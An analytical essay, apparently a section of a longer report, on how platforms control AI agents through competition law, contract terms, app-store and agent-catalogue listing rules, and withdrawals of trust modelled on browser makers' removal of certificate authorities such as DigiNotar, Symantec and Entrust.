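Meta tested this with WhatsApp, its messaging app. Companies can talk to WhatsApp users through a business interface, and OpenAI and Microsoft had used it to offer their AI assistants, so that someone could message ChatGPT like any other contact. In October 2025 Meta announced terms barring companies whose main product was a general-purpose AI assistant, effective 15 January 2026 for existing assistants. An airline could still use AI to answer questions about bookings, but ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot could no longer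 be offered there, while Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, remained available.

Meta said that it had designed the interface for businesses to serve their customers, and that the chatbots sent more messages than it was built to handle. An owner might reasonably give either reason. But the load would also have justified charging for messages or limiting their number, and the terms treated services differently according to what they sold, even if they sent the same number of messages.

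Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms in December 2025, and the European Commission opened its own investigation that month. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta that it intended to impose interim measures, which apply before an investigation is finished. It can impose them only if there is a likely breach of competition law and an urgent risk of serious, irreparable harm to competition. The Commission's preliminary view was that Meta was probably dominant in consumer messaging, that WhatsApp was an important way for AI assistants to reach people, and that shutting rivals out could permanently weaken the smaller ones.

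Meta disputed that WhatsApp mattered so much, pointing out that people could also get AI assistants from app stores, websites and the makers of their devices. This is the central dispute in the case, and both sides have a point. Anyone with a phone can install ChatGPT, but the maker of a new, little-known assistant may find it much easier to win users in an app they already open every day than to persuade them to install another.

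In March 2026 Meta offered to let rival assistants back onto WhatsApp in Europe for a year if their makers paid a fee for each message. A high enough fee can have the same effect as a ban. If the fee were five cents a message, a user who received 20 replies a day would cost the assistant's maker a dollar a day, far more than most free services earn from one person. Meta would not have to pay another company to offer Meta AI on WhatsApp.

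The Commission issued its order against Meta on 9 June 2026 and published its reasons in October. Meta appealed. Under EU law, a company that appeals a Commission decision must still comply unless the court suspends the decision.

The same case would be harder to bring against Amazon's block on shopping agents. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Google's refusal to let an Italian app for charging electric cars work with Android Auto, its software for car screens. The court held that such a refusal can be an abuse even if the app could survive without the platform, provided the dominant company built the platform for others to use as well as itself. Meta opened WhatsApp's business interface to outside companies and then excluded some of them. Amazon never invited other companies' agents to shop in its customers' accounts, so a complainant would probably have to meet the older, stricter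 test of showing that access is indispensable.

Under the same judgment, a dominant company may refuse if admitting the app would endanger the platform's security or would be technically impossible. The owner can therefore still argue risk under competition law, but has to prove it to someone else.

### Slack's terms and the customer's own data

Contract law mostly helps platforms, because they write the contracts. One example is Slack, a workplace messaging service, where the user is an employer whose account holds years of its staff's conversations.

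Salesforce owns Slack and sells its own AI agents. In May 2025 it changed the terms for Slack's API, the interface through which outside programs read messages. The new terms ban bulk exports and the training of large language models on data obtained through the API. They also bar outside companies from keeping long-term copies of messages or indexing them, even if the employer has agreed. Glean, which sells software for searching all of a company's documents and messages, told its customers that the change would hamper their use of their own data.

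Salesforce backed the terms with technical limits. A commercial app from outside Slack's marketplace can request a channel's messages only once a minute and receives at most 15 per request. Reading a million messages at that rate would take more than six weeks. Apps that an employer builds for its own use are exempt. A bank with programmers can therefore write an agent that searches its Slack history thoroughly, while a small law firm that wants to buy one has to choose from products that Slack's rules allow.

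Salesforce presented the change as protection for customers' data, and that argument has some merit. If an outside company keeps its own copy of a private conversation, the copy may survive after someone deletes the original, or remain accessible to an employee who has left the channel. An employer may also consent when some of the people who wrote the messages haven't. But these concerns don't explain why an employer that understands the risks can't accept them, when it is allowed to build a similar tool itself.

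Slack later offered outside developers another interface, which lets an agent search messages when someone asks a question but not keep a copy. Besides controlling access, the terms thus favour agents that search Slack each time over agents that hold their own index, and Slack can monitor, limit or end those searches. For an employer whose records are all in Slack, and whose staff would resist moving, this comes close to de facto regulation of how its agents may work.

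A contract claim can also succeed where a hacking claim fails. The data company hiQ copied public profiles from LinkedIn, and the Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that collecting public data this way was not access "without authorization" under the CFAA. But the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. Ropes & Gray report that the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban. Amazon now appears to be taking a similar route against Perplexity.

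Contracts normally bind only those who agreed to them, so claims based on a site's terms are less certain. Outside developers accept Slack's API terms when they build an app, so Salesforce can enforce the terms against them directly. Amazon's Conditions of Use are an agreement with its customers. To hold Perplexity liable, Amazon must show that Perplexity itself agreed to some terms or establish another basis for liability, for instance that it induced customers to break theirs. The Ninth Circuit left such claims open.

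Amazon could instead sue its customers, but it seems very unlikely that a shop would want to do so over a few boxes of toner. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, warns more generally that if websites use contracts to build more barriers, people could break the law by accident whenever they visit a site without studying its terms. But he also asks why the law shouldn't support a wish that Amazon has expressed so clearly. Site owners need some legal power to refuse access so that they can stop hostile attacks, but they will also claim more power than they need.

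### How far the law limits a platform's rules

After the Ninth Circuit's ruling, a platform in the western United States probably cannot use hacking law against the maker of an agent that works as the evidence before the court showed Comet's Assistant did. The ruling removes a severe threat, since the CFAA carries criminal penalties. This matters most to small developers, who may give up a product rather than risk a lawsuit. The ruling does little to help if the platform can detect the agent, because the platform can then block the agent without going to court.

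Competition law applies to the block itself, so it is the most direct limit on a platform's power over agents. However, it covers only companies with enough market power and depends on regulators who are willing to act. Even in an urgent case, nearly five months passed between the date WhatsApp's ban took full effect and the Commission's order, and a new company can run out of money in less time. A successful case also does not give users a general right to bring any agent they like. It helps rivals whose exclusion harms competition, so it may not help an agent that competes with nobody.

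On balance, contract law strengthens platforms. Most people accept the standard terms, which the platform can usually change later. A platform rarely needs to sue over a breach, because it can suspend the account. However, a very large customer may be able to negotiate an exception before signing, and courts sometimes refuse to enforce unfair terms against consumers.

If Amazon blocks an office manager's agent, the law would therefore give her little help. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning makes it unlikely that she has committed a crime, but it gives her no way past the block. A competition authority might eventually examine Amazon's rule, but probably too late to help with her toner order. If she disguises the agent and Amazon notices, she could lose the account.

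## Marketplace listing and the precedent of app stores

Amazon blocked Muse from its own shop, but people could still get Muse and use it elsewhere. A company that runs a software catalogue can keep an agent from reaching customers at all, if they have nowhere else to get it. Listing means having an entry in such a catalogue, where customers look for software to install or connect. How much a refusal matters depends on what other ways there are to reach them:

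- **Only route.** The device or service accepts software from one store and nowhere else. For ordinary iPhone users, Apple's App Store was like this for most of its history.
- **Default route.** Most people use the store, but they can also install software from other places, as they can on a Mac or an Android phone.
- **Open index.** Anyone who meets a few formal conditions can add an entry, and customers are free to ignore the list. The open registry for MCP connectors works this way.

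Apple has been accepting and rejecting apps since 2008, so there is much more evidence about app stores than about catalogues of agents.

### How Apple reviews an app

The written rules are in Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, which cover safety, performance, business, design and law. The developer of a shopping assistant for the iPhone would go through these steps:

1. The developer submits a finished app, with a working login so that Apple's reviewer can try all of it, and describes any features that aren't obvious.
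2. Apple scans the app for malware, and a reviewer checks it against the guidelines.
3. Apple approves or rejects the app. After a rejection, the developer can discuss it with the review team, change the app or appeal.
4. Apple can still remove the app later, for instance if it stops working or turns out to have a hidden feature.
5. If the developer has cheated or repeatedly misled people, Apple can also expel them from its developer programme. Some expelled developers can return if Apple approves a written plan for improvement.

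Apple writes the App Store guidelines, applies them and decides the appeals. It also leaves itself a lot of discretion. It says it will reject anything "over the line", explains the line by quoting a judge's remark, "I'll know it when I see it", and adds that a new kind of app may lead to a new rule at any time. Developers do get some protection, because Apple promises not to delay bug fixes for an existing app over a guideline violation unless the violation concerns law or safety.

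Apple's reviewers have a lot to inspect. At its developer conference in June 2026, Apple said it was receiving more than 1,000 app submissions an hour, according to *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood* (Burkhardt, 2026). "Vibe coding" means describing an app in ordinary language and letting an AI model write it, so people who can't program can submit apps too.

Apple's developer news page, whose latest item is *Siri AI is now open to all developers*, also includes a report that the company stopped more than 150,000 unsafe apps in the previous year and closed more than 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse. These totals show that Apple enforces its rules on a large scale, but not how many bad apps it missed or good ones it rejected by mistake.

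In 2024 Apple caught more than 17,000 apps that behaved well during review and changed afterwards, according to Gadget Hacks' *Apple App Store Agentic AI*. One scam app that got through, an imitation of the cryptocurrency wallet company Ledger, reportedly took about $9.5 million from users before Apple removed it. Mendes (2026) reported in *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* that Apple gave its ban on such "bait-and-switch" apps a separate guideline in October 2026. The same problem is likely to be worse with agents, which decide what to do while they are running.

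### A privacy rule for other companies' apps

Apple's best-known rule for other companies is App Tracking Transparency. Since April 2021, an app has had to ask permission, in a standard box that Apple designed, before tracking someone across other companies' apps and websites. If the user refuses, the iPhone withholds its advertising identifier, a code that lets advertisers recognise the same phone in different apps. Apple's guidelines also forbid developers to pay users for agreeing or lock them out for refusing.

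This rule meets all four conditions for de facto regulation. It covers apps in general, Apple wrote it for other companies, and Apple enforces it through the phone's software and app reviewers. A developer could avoid it only by giving up iPhone users. In February 2022 Meta told investors that the change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue that year. Meta had an interest in blaming Apple for slower growth, but few government privacy rules have had effects of that size on a single company.

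In *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues compared versions of 1,759 apps from the UK store from before and after the rule. The rule stopped apps from collecting the advertising identifier without permission, but the average number of tracking libraries, ready-made code that sends data to advertising and analytics companies, stayed about the same. The researchers also found some apps computing a substitute identifier from the phone's characteristics, which Apple forbids.

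The study also checked Apple's privacy labels, in which developers declare what data their apps collect. For about a fifth of the labelled apps, developers declared none. Roughly 80% of those apps contained at least one tracking library, and nearly 70% contacted a known tracking company's server as soon as someone opened them. An app may contain a library without using it, so the second figure is better evidence that labels were wrong. The labels were still new at the time, and developers may have become more careful since.

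Apple's control over the identifier worked because the phone withheld the data. The bans on substitute identifiers and false labels relied on reviewers noticing violations and worked much less well. The same difference is likely in agent catalogues. An agent gateway that blocks payments above $200 will probably be more reliable than a developer's promise to a catalogue that its agent won't make them.

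Competition authorities objected to how Apple designed the rule. In March 2025 the French authority fined Apple €150 million. It accepted the aim of protecting privacy, but found that Apple's prompt didn't satisfy European privacy law by itself, so other companies' apps had to ask for consent a second time. This was hardest on small publishers, which depend most on advertising sold through outside companies. The Italian authority fined Apple €98.6 million that December for similar reasons. Apple adjusted its European consent requirements in August 2026, according to 150sec (2026).

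The rule may well have benefited users even though it disadvantaged Apple's competitors. The French authority asked whether the burden on other companies was necessary for the privacy benefit, which is also a sensible test for a catalogue's rules on agents.

### What the courts and the EU have changed

Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple in 2020 over its control of app distribution and payments. Epic lost most of its claims, but in 2021 the court ordered Apple to let US developers include buttons and links to other ways of paying. In January 2024 Apple allowed the links but charged a 27% commission on purchases made within seven days of a tap (Indie Tooling, *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers*, 2026). A developer who also had to pay a card processor would have saved little or nothing by using a link.

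In April 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt of court and barred any commission on these purchases. The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding that December but overturned the total ban on commission, according to IPWatchdog's *High Court Grants Cert in Apple’s Challenge to Ninth Circuit Contempt Ruling* (2026). Apple may charge for costs that are "genuinely and reasonably necessary" to support the links, once Gonzalez Rogers approves a rate. It has proposed 15% for most apps and 5% for small businesses' apps. Epic replies that Apple's own figures justify no commission. The judge hadn't set a rate by mid-November 2026, so for now developers pay no commission.

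The Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal on 11 January 2027. The 2021 order didn't mention commissions, and the question in *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026) is whether a court can punish a company for violating an order's "spirit" when its text doesn't cover what the company did. The US Solicitor General supported Apple on this point in a brief, according to *Amicus briefs show strong support of Apple's arguments* (AppleInsider, 2026). *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* (Levytam, 2026) reports that Spotify and Microsoft also support Epic. Epic's brief warns that Apple's standard would lead to "a never-ending game of whack-a-mole" (quoted in Law360, *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'*).

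Epic's warning applies to any order requiring a platform to open up. The platform can comply but attach a new condition, such as a fee, that makes the opening worthless. If Apple wins, a court that wants to open a catalogue to rival agents will have to anticipate such conditions and forbid each one. The case has not limited Apple's power to reject an app.

The European Union went further with its Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes duties on very large platforms designated as gatekeepers. According to Apple's *Changes for apps in the European Union*, developers there have been able since 2024 to take payments outside Apple's system, distribute apps through other marketplaces or their own websites, and run marketplaces themselves. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for preventing app makers from directing users to cheaper offers elsewhere (Fortune (2025)).

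In August 2026 Apple announced a single set of business terms for the EU, effective 1 October, and said they resolved its disagreements with the Commission (Apple, 2026). Apple charges a standard commission of 26% on apps that use its payment system. For apps from outside the App Store, it takes 5% of digital sales instead of the earlier fee per installation, according to *New EU App Store Terms to Comply With DMA* (2026). The Commission welcomed the terms and said it would monitor them, according to *Apple changes app distribution terms to end EU fight over DMA compliance* (Crofts, 2026).

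Developers in the EU can distribute apps through other marketplaces and websites, but Apple still sets some of the rules for those apps. They must pass notarisation, a check against a shorter list of guidelines than Apple uses for the App Store. In February 2026, that list included App Tracking Transparency and a ban on apps that download code to change what they do, but not the ban on pornography.

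### Apps that act, and apps that make other apps

Guideline 2.5.2 has become one of Apple's most important rules for AI. It bars an app from downloading, installing or running code that adds or changes features in itself or in another app. Apple wrote the rule so that people would use the same app it had inspected. Vibe-coding apps conflict with that purpose because they generate code that Apple has not reviewed.

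In March 2026, MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps* (2026) reported that Apple was holding back updates to Replit and Vibecode. Replit used a web page inside its own app to show users the apps they had made. People familiar with the matter said Apple would probably approve Replit's update if it opened those apps in an outside browser, and Vibecode's if Vibecode stopped creating software for Apple devices. Replit hadn't been able to update its app since January and had fallen from first to third in Apple's ranking of free developer tools, a drop it blamed partly on the delay.

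Apple replied that it had no rule against vibe coding and had only applied a long-standing guideline. The guideline's wording supports this, but the two suggested changes have different justifications. When a preview opens in a browser, much the same code runs on the same phone, though the user can more easily see that it isn't part of the app Apple reviewed. Stopping Vibecode from making software for Apple devices would reduce the flow of unreviewed apps, but it would also protect Xcode, Apple's own app development tool, from a competitor. Gadget Hacks overstates the rule by calling it a complete ban on vibe-coding tools, since Replit's app stayed in the store throughout.

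Google has a similar rule for its Play store, with an exception. Apps may not download executable code from elsewhere unless it runs in an interpreter with only indirect access to the phone's functions, as JavaScript in a web page does. A preview like Replit's would fall under the exception. Apple therefore had a choice, since Google accepts the risk that Apple refused. Google also requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive results.

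Since November 2025, Apple has required apps to get explicit permission before sharing personal data with another company's AI, according to *New guidelines by Apple curb how apps send user data* (dig.watch). An assistant that sends a user's email to an outside model must therefore ask first. That month, Apple also tightened its rules on software that runs inside another app, such as mini apps (Sifaoui, 2025, *Apple updates App Store rules on data use, age-gating, external software*).

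For agents, Apple seems to prefer actions that developers declare in advance. Its App Intents system lets a developer list what an app can do and the exact information each action needs. Gadget Hacks gives the example of an app that records how much water someone drinks. Apple's assistant can tell the app to log an amount and get a result back, but it can't use any action the developer hasn't listed. Reviewers can inspect the listed actions before release, which they can't do with an agent's plans.

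In autumn 2026 Apple opened a preview in which any developer can use App Intents to connect an app to Siri AI, the new version of its assistant, so that Siri AI can book a table or place an order in the app. Developers will be able to submit these apps in the spring. Apple has promised to publish the terms and usage policies later, so developers are building for Siri AI before they know the conditions. Siri AI isn't available on iPhones in the EU, where Apple says it is trying to reach a solution with the authorities.

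Apple was also reportedly drafting privacy and security standards for apps that contain agents. Gadget Hacks attributes this to unnamed sources of the news site AppleInsider, so the report is weak evidence of what Apple will do. The list of changes Apple published with its October guidelines has no separate category for agents.

Mac users can install agents from any website, but Apple still controls what those agents can access. Some apps ask for Full Disk Access, a permission meant for backup software that exposes nearly everything on the computer, including mail, messages and browsing history. Apple says it will make this permission harder to grant, partly because AI agents are becoming more autonomous. The change will also apply to agents installed from outside the App Store.

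### The catalogues for agents and connectors

The MCP registry is the closest to an open index. Listing is free, but when the registry opened in preview in September 2025, publishers had to prove they controlled the name they used, such as a GitHub account or an internet domain, so that a stranger couldn't publish a connector under Stripe's name. The registry stores a description of each connector and a link to its code, and leaves security scanning to the services that host the code and to other catalogues that build on the list. Its maintainers can remove spam, malicious code and impersonators after someone reports them. An entry is therefore some evidence of who published a connector, but almost no evidence that the connector is safe.

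Anthropic and OpenAI are stricter about what they list in the directories inside their assistants. Anthropic's 2025 policy asked connector makers for a privacy policy, working examples and a test account. It excluded connectors that transfer money or carry out financial transactions for users. OpenAI began accepting apps for ChatGPT's directory in December 2025 and reviews each one before listing it. Its first guidelines allowed apps to sell physical goods but not digital ones such as subscriptions. Under these rules, a connector that paid for toner could qualify for OpenAI's directory but not Anthropic's, so people whose employer provides only Claude couldn't find it in their assistant's directory.

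Salesforce opened AgentExchange in March 2025 for agents and components that work inside its business software. As with its older app marketplace, Salesforce reviews the security of products before listing them publicly. It has typically taken 15% of revenue from products sold this way. The review makes sense for software that will read a company's customer records, but a small developer has to spend time and money on it before making a sale.

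AWS, Microsoft and Google run marketplaces where companies buy agents along with other business software. AWS added a category for agents and tools in July 2025, and that September Microsoft merged its marketplaces into one with a section for AI apps and agents. The three companies have usually charged sellers about 3% on subscription software, roughly a tenth of Apple's traditional 30%. Sellers can avoid the fee by signing contracts directly with customers, which limits what the marketplaces can charge.

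Large customers often commit to spending a certain amount with a cloud company over several years, and some purchases from the company's marketplace count towards that total. A purchasing department with money left to spend may therefore choose a listed agent over a slightly better unlisted one, even though nobody has forbidden the unlisted one.

### Can a company just install an unlisted agent?

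App stores are a good precedent for how catalogue owners behave. The owner writes general rules, has limited time to inspect products, and can remove products from the catalogue. It may also compete with the companies it reviews, as Apple does with makers of vibe-coding apps and as Salesforce, Microsoft and OpenAI do with makers of other agents. App stores are a much weaker precedent for how hard it is to avoid the rules.

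If Anthropic rejects a stationery shop's connector because it takes payments, the shop can send the connector's address to a company that wants to order from it, and the company's administrator can add it to the company's assistant manually. In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers a way to connect unlisted tools. The company can also use the connector with an open model running on its own servers. iPhone users outside the EU and Japan have no comparable way to get an app that Apple has rejected.

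A developer whose app Apple rejects can still offer iPhone users a website, and Apple points out in its guidelines that "there is always the open Internet". A website may serve a newspaper or a shop nearly as well as an app, but it works poorly for an agent that needs to act in other apps, because a web page can't reach into them. The App Store has therefore been the only route to iPhone users for some kinds of software, including most agents.

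A company that installs an unlisted agent needs someone to check the code, read the contract and take the blame if the agent leaks customer records. A bank has staff for this, but a ten-person law firm may treat the directory as its security review and install only what it finds there. The firm does this for convenience and could stop. The agent's maker has a harder problem, because it must persuade each firm separately to make an exception.

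Administrators can also make a default route the only one for their staff. Many companies let employees install software only from an approved list, and the easiest list to approve is the one the vendor has already checked. For the staff, this is a management decision by their employer. But if thousands of employers adopt the same vendor's list without close review, the vendor's entry rules determine which agents can be used in those workplaces. How often this happens is a better measure of a catalogue's power than the number of products it lists.

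Consumers are in a weaker position than companies, and the app store precedent fits phones best. Google has traditionally let Android users install apps from outside its store. In August 2025 it announced that certified Android phones would require all apps, whatever their source, to come from developers whose identity Google had verified, starting in four countries in September 2026. After protests, it promised experienced users a way around the requirement. Identity checks are far less restrictive than Apple's review, but they would let Google block a developer's apps outside its own store as well.

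Assistants may also make listing more valuable by choosing software on the user's behalf. Someone who searches an app store for "toner" can scroll past the first result or open a browser instead, but someone who asks an assistant to order toner may never learn which shops it considered. If the assistant looks only in its own directory, an unlisted shop loses the sale even when the customer could have connected it in a minute. Meta's exclusion of rival assistants from WhatsApp raised a similar worry because those assistants, like the unlisted shop, were still available elsewhere.

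A shop is best protected against this if customers can easily add it themselves and make it their default. Business customers of several assistants can already add shops themselves. On the iPhone, the shop needs an app that Apple has approved and actions that Siri AI can use, on terms that Apple has not yet published.

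## Withdrawal of trust and the precedent of certificate authorities

A catalogue that rejects an agent keeps new customers from finding it. Withdrawing trust from an agent already in use can do more damage, because people may depend on it. An identity provider can stop issuing tokens to the agent, or Cloudflare can drop it from its list of verified bots. The agent's software still runs, but other systems no longer accept its credentials.

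Browser makers have withdrawn trust from certificate authorities, the organisations that issue the certificates browsers use to verify a website's identity. They acted against DigiNotar in 2011, Symantec in 2017 and Entrust in 2024, and none of the three still runs the certificate business it had before.

### The chain from a website to a browser

When an office manager opens the toner shop's website, her browser has to make sure that it has reached the shop's server and not an impostor's. The shop proves this with a certificate, a signed file that links its domain to a public key. A certificate authority issued the file after checking that the shop controlled the domain. The browser then follows a chain of signatures, as *The Boon and Bane of Cross-Signing* (2020) explains:

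1. The authority signed the shop's certificate with the key of an intermediate certificate, which it uses for everyday work.
2. It signed the intermediate certificate with the key of its root certificate.
3. The browser looks for that root certificate in its root store, a list of the roots it trusts.

If the root certificate is missing from the list that a software company keeps, the visitor gets a warning instead of the page. The list and the rules for staying on it make up a root programme.

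Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla run the main root programmes. Each sets its own standards for admitting and removing authorities, and *Certificate Root Stores* (2021) found that their lists of trusted authorities were diverging. An authority can't just choose the most lenient programme, because its customers want every visitor's browser to accept their certificates. It may lose those customers if even one large browser maker refuses it. Root programmes thus meet all four conditions for de facto regulation.

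### DigiNotar loses its place within days

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose customers included the Dutch government. Hackers broke into its servers in June 2011 and began issuing certificates for other people's domains in July. Someone with a false certificate for google.com who can also redirect a user's traffic can pose as Gmail and read the user's messages.

DigiNotar noticed false certificates on 19 July and cancelled the ones it found, but it didn't tell Mozilla, even though some were for Mozilla's add-ons site. The attack became public on 29 August, after Chrome had warned a user in Iran. DigiNotar then hired the security company Fox-IT to investigate. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, by Fox-IT's chief executive (Prins, 2011), counted 531 false certificates. About 300,000 internet addresses, more than 99% of them in Iran, had encountered the false certificate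 for Google. A single weak password had given the hackers access to all the servers that issued certificates.

Revocation, or cancelling a credential before it expires, couldn't repair the damage at DigiNotar. The false Google certificate didn't appear in DigiNotar's records, so nobody knew how many other certificates were missing from them. DigiNotar's service for checking whether a certificate was still valid normally reported "good" for any certificate it had no record of. Browser makers couldn't identify every bad certificate to block, so they stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether.

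Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gave three reasons for removing DigiNotar: it had kept quiet about the breach, the extent of the breach was unknown, and people were already using the false certificates. Another authority, Comodo, had issued false certificates earlier that year but reported them immediately, and Mozilla continued to trust it. Some commenters on the post suspected that Comodo was too big to remove. Others answered that punishing an authority for an honest report would teach other authorities to hide their mistakes. Mozilla's stated reasons fit the second explanation, but Comodo was both larger and more open than DigiNotar, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

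Mozilla at first exempted the certificates that DigiNotar issued for public services from its withdrawal of trust, at the request of the Dutch government, whose computer emergency team had judged them safe. An audit led the government to withdraw its own trust on 2 September and advise citizens not to log in to the affected sites, as Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011) reported. Mozilla then ended the exemption. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* described DigiNotar's certificate business as finished at that point, and a Dutch court declared the company bankrupt later that month.

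One commenter, Ken Dawber, accused Mozilla of acting as "Judge, Jury and Executioner" and harming innocent customers without a fair trial. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla replied that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Mozilla's products, and that users who disagreed could choose another browser. The second point is weak, because other browser makers were removing DigiNotar too and a town hall can't choose which browser its residents use. Veditz argued more convincingly that leaving DigiNotar on the list would have endangered many more people than removing it.

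### Symantec and Entrust get more notice

Symantec was a much larger authority, and its case took longer. In January 2017 someone posted evidence of questionable Symantec certificates to a public Mozilla discussion group. The resulting investigation found that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time that those organisations had security weaknesses. *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (Google, 2017) described this as part of a pattern going back several years.

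Google's first proposal would have shortened the accepted age of Symantec's certificates with each new version of Chrome, starting at 33 months in June 2017, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center. After a long public debate, Google settled on a plan that gave customers more time but ended trust in all of Symantec's old infrastructure:

- From about 17 April 2018, Chrome would reject Symantec certificates issued before June 2016.
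- From about 23 October 2018, it would reject the rest, apart from a few issued by independently run authorities under Symantec's roots.

After Google's September announcement, customers had about seven months to replace the older certificates and just over 13 months to replace the others. They could get replacements from any authority that Chrome trusted. Some had to replace certificates twice, because replacements from Symantec's old systems would also stop working in October. In April, Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) was still warning site owners that their sites would break. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, rather than build a new system that browser makers would accept. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* calls the result a consensus among browser makers.

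Entrust's removal resulted from accumulated problems rather than a single disaster. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of compliance failures, broken promises to improve and a lack of measurable progress in response to public incident reports. Google announced the decision on 27 June 2024 and set it to take effect on 12 November, about four and a half months later.

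This time Google let Chrome keep accepting certificates that Entrust had issued before the deadline until they expired, which could be more than a year later. Website owners therefore had until their next renewal to find another authority. Companies that used Entrust certificates on internal networks could override the decision on their own computers. Entrust sold its public certificate business to another authority, Sectigo, in 2025.

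The decision didn't apply to Chrome on iPhones, because Apple doesn't let Chrome use Google's root store there. A competitor that controls the platform can therefore limit a company's power to withdraw trust from others.

### A public record of every certificate

Google could act on Entrust's record partly because certificate authorities now work in public. After the DigiNotar attack, engineers at Google developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of the certificates that authorities issue. An authority sends each certificate to a log, and the log's operator returns a signed timestamp as a promise to include it. Chrome rejects certificates without these timestamps. The log's mathematical structure makes it possible to detect whether an operator has later deleted or changed an entry.

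The logs don't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, but they make it hard to hide. The toner shop can monitor them for certificates in its name. If it finds one it never requested, it has evidence that doesn't depend on the authority's account.

Google also used the log's timestamps to enforce its decision against Entrust, because they come from someone other than the authority that issued the certificate. The authority writes the issue date in the certificate itself, and CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) notes that authorities had repeatedly backdated certificates to get around deadlines.

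### Losing a vote and getting the rule anyway

The CA/Browser Forum is a voluntary group in which certificate authorities and browser makers agree on minimum standards. A proposal needs two-thirds of the votes cast by authorities and 50% plus one of those cast by browser makers and other companies whose software uses certificates. Under its *Bylaws*, the group has "no regulatory or industry powers", but its standards are binding in practice because root programmes require authorities to follow them.

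In 2019 Google proposed cutting the maximum life of a certificate from 825 days to about 13 months. All seven browser and software makers that voted supported it, but certificate authorities voted 20 to 11 against it, leaving the proposal ten votes short. Bailey (2019), in *Ballot SC22*, wrote that Entrust opposed the proposal because it addressed hypothetical problems without a full security analysis and because customers disliked it. In a DigiCert poll, 81% of the customers who responded were opposed, and 70% had no automation for replacing certificates, so they would have had to do much of the extra work by hand.

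Apple imposed the limit on its own a few months later. The Next Web's *Safari will soon reject any HTTPS certificate valid for more than 13 months* (2020) reported that Safari would reject new certificates valid for more than 398 days from September 2020. *Apple's announcement on 1 year certs during F2F* (Coclin, 2020) passed on Apple's clarification that it would also treat any such certificate as a policy violation, for which it could remove the issuing authority altogether. Apple's rule thus covered certificates for every browser, so an authority couldn't safely sell longer ones even to customers who didn't care about Safari.

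In 2025 Apple proposed cutting the maximum certificate lifetime further, to 47 days by March 2029, and no certificate authority voted against it. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 authorities in favour and five abstaining, including Entrust. Some may have been persuaded, but the authorities also knew from experience that a browser maker could impose the limit without their agreement.

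Entrust had therefore opposed the browser makers on an important rule five years before Google stopped trusting its certificates. Nothing in Google's published reasons suggests revenge. But if Google had kept its reasons and evidence private, nobody outside the company could have ruled revenge out.

### Europe tries to limit the browser makers' discretion

The European Union has a competing way of deciding which certificate issuers to trust. Under its eIDAS regulation on electronic identification, national authorities supervise companies that issue "qualified" website certificates, which confirm the identity of a site's owner as well as the site's domain. Browser makers were free to ignore these certificates until lawmakers revised Article 45 of the regulation.

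Supporters of the change argued that qualified certificates give users independent assurance about who owns a site and help prevent fraud, an argument reproduced in *Response to eIDAS briefing note* (2023). Opponents thought the change would weaken the only effective discipline that certificate authorities faced. In November 2023 the open-source security foundation OpenSSF (2023) signed an industry statement warning that browsers might have to recognise certificate authorities that root programmes had rejected, or had removed after repeated failures.

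The version the European Union adopted in 2024 requires browsers to recognise qualified certificates and display the owner's identity. Browser makers may not add mandatory requirements of their own. They may take precautions against particular certificates if they have substantiated concerns about a security breach or loss of integrity, but they must notify the Commission, the national supervisor, the certificate's owner and its issuer. The supervisor then investigates. If it lets the certificate keep its qualified status, it must ask the browser maker to end the precautions.

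This is close to the outside judge Dawber wanted in 2011. DigiNotar's case would fit the exception easily, because there had been a break-in. Entrust's would fit less easily, because a long record of broken promises isn't a breach of any identified certificate. The Dutch government's first assessment of DigiNotar also shows that a public body can be wrong about an authority it relies on, though the government corrected itself within days.

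An explanatory passage in the regulation eases the conflict by leaving browser makers free to secure web traffic as they choose. In December 2025 the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025) set technical standards, which apply from 6 January 2027 and allow an issuer to bind a qualified certificate to another certificate. A browser could then rely on an authority from its own list for the secure connection and use the qualified certificate only to display the owner's name. Mozilla has already switched on support in desktop Firefox, as its developer keeler recorded in *enable QWACs by default on desktop*. This arrangement will be tested when a browser maker wants to remove an issuer that a government wants to keep.

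### A certificate doesn't vouch for conduct

The toner shop's certificate shows only that the shop controls its domain. A fraudulent shop that never delivers what it sells can get one just as easily. This narrow purpose makes authorities fairly easy to judge. For example, an authority that issues a certificate for google.com that Google didn't request has clearly made an error.

Agent schemes are meant to vouch for behaviour as well as identity. Cloudflare withdraws verified status from bots that abuse a site's stated preferences, and Microsoft rates an agent's risk from its behaviour. Some behaviour is easy to check, such as whether an agent sends a false name, but much of it has to be judged. If 100 people out of a million use a shopping agent to test stolen cards, its maker may have been careless or may have done everything reasonable to stop them. A public log can expose a false certificate,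 but it could not show whether the maker was careless.

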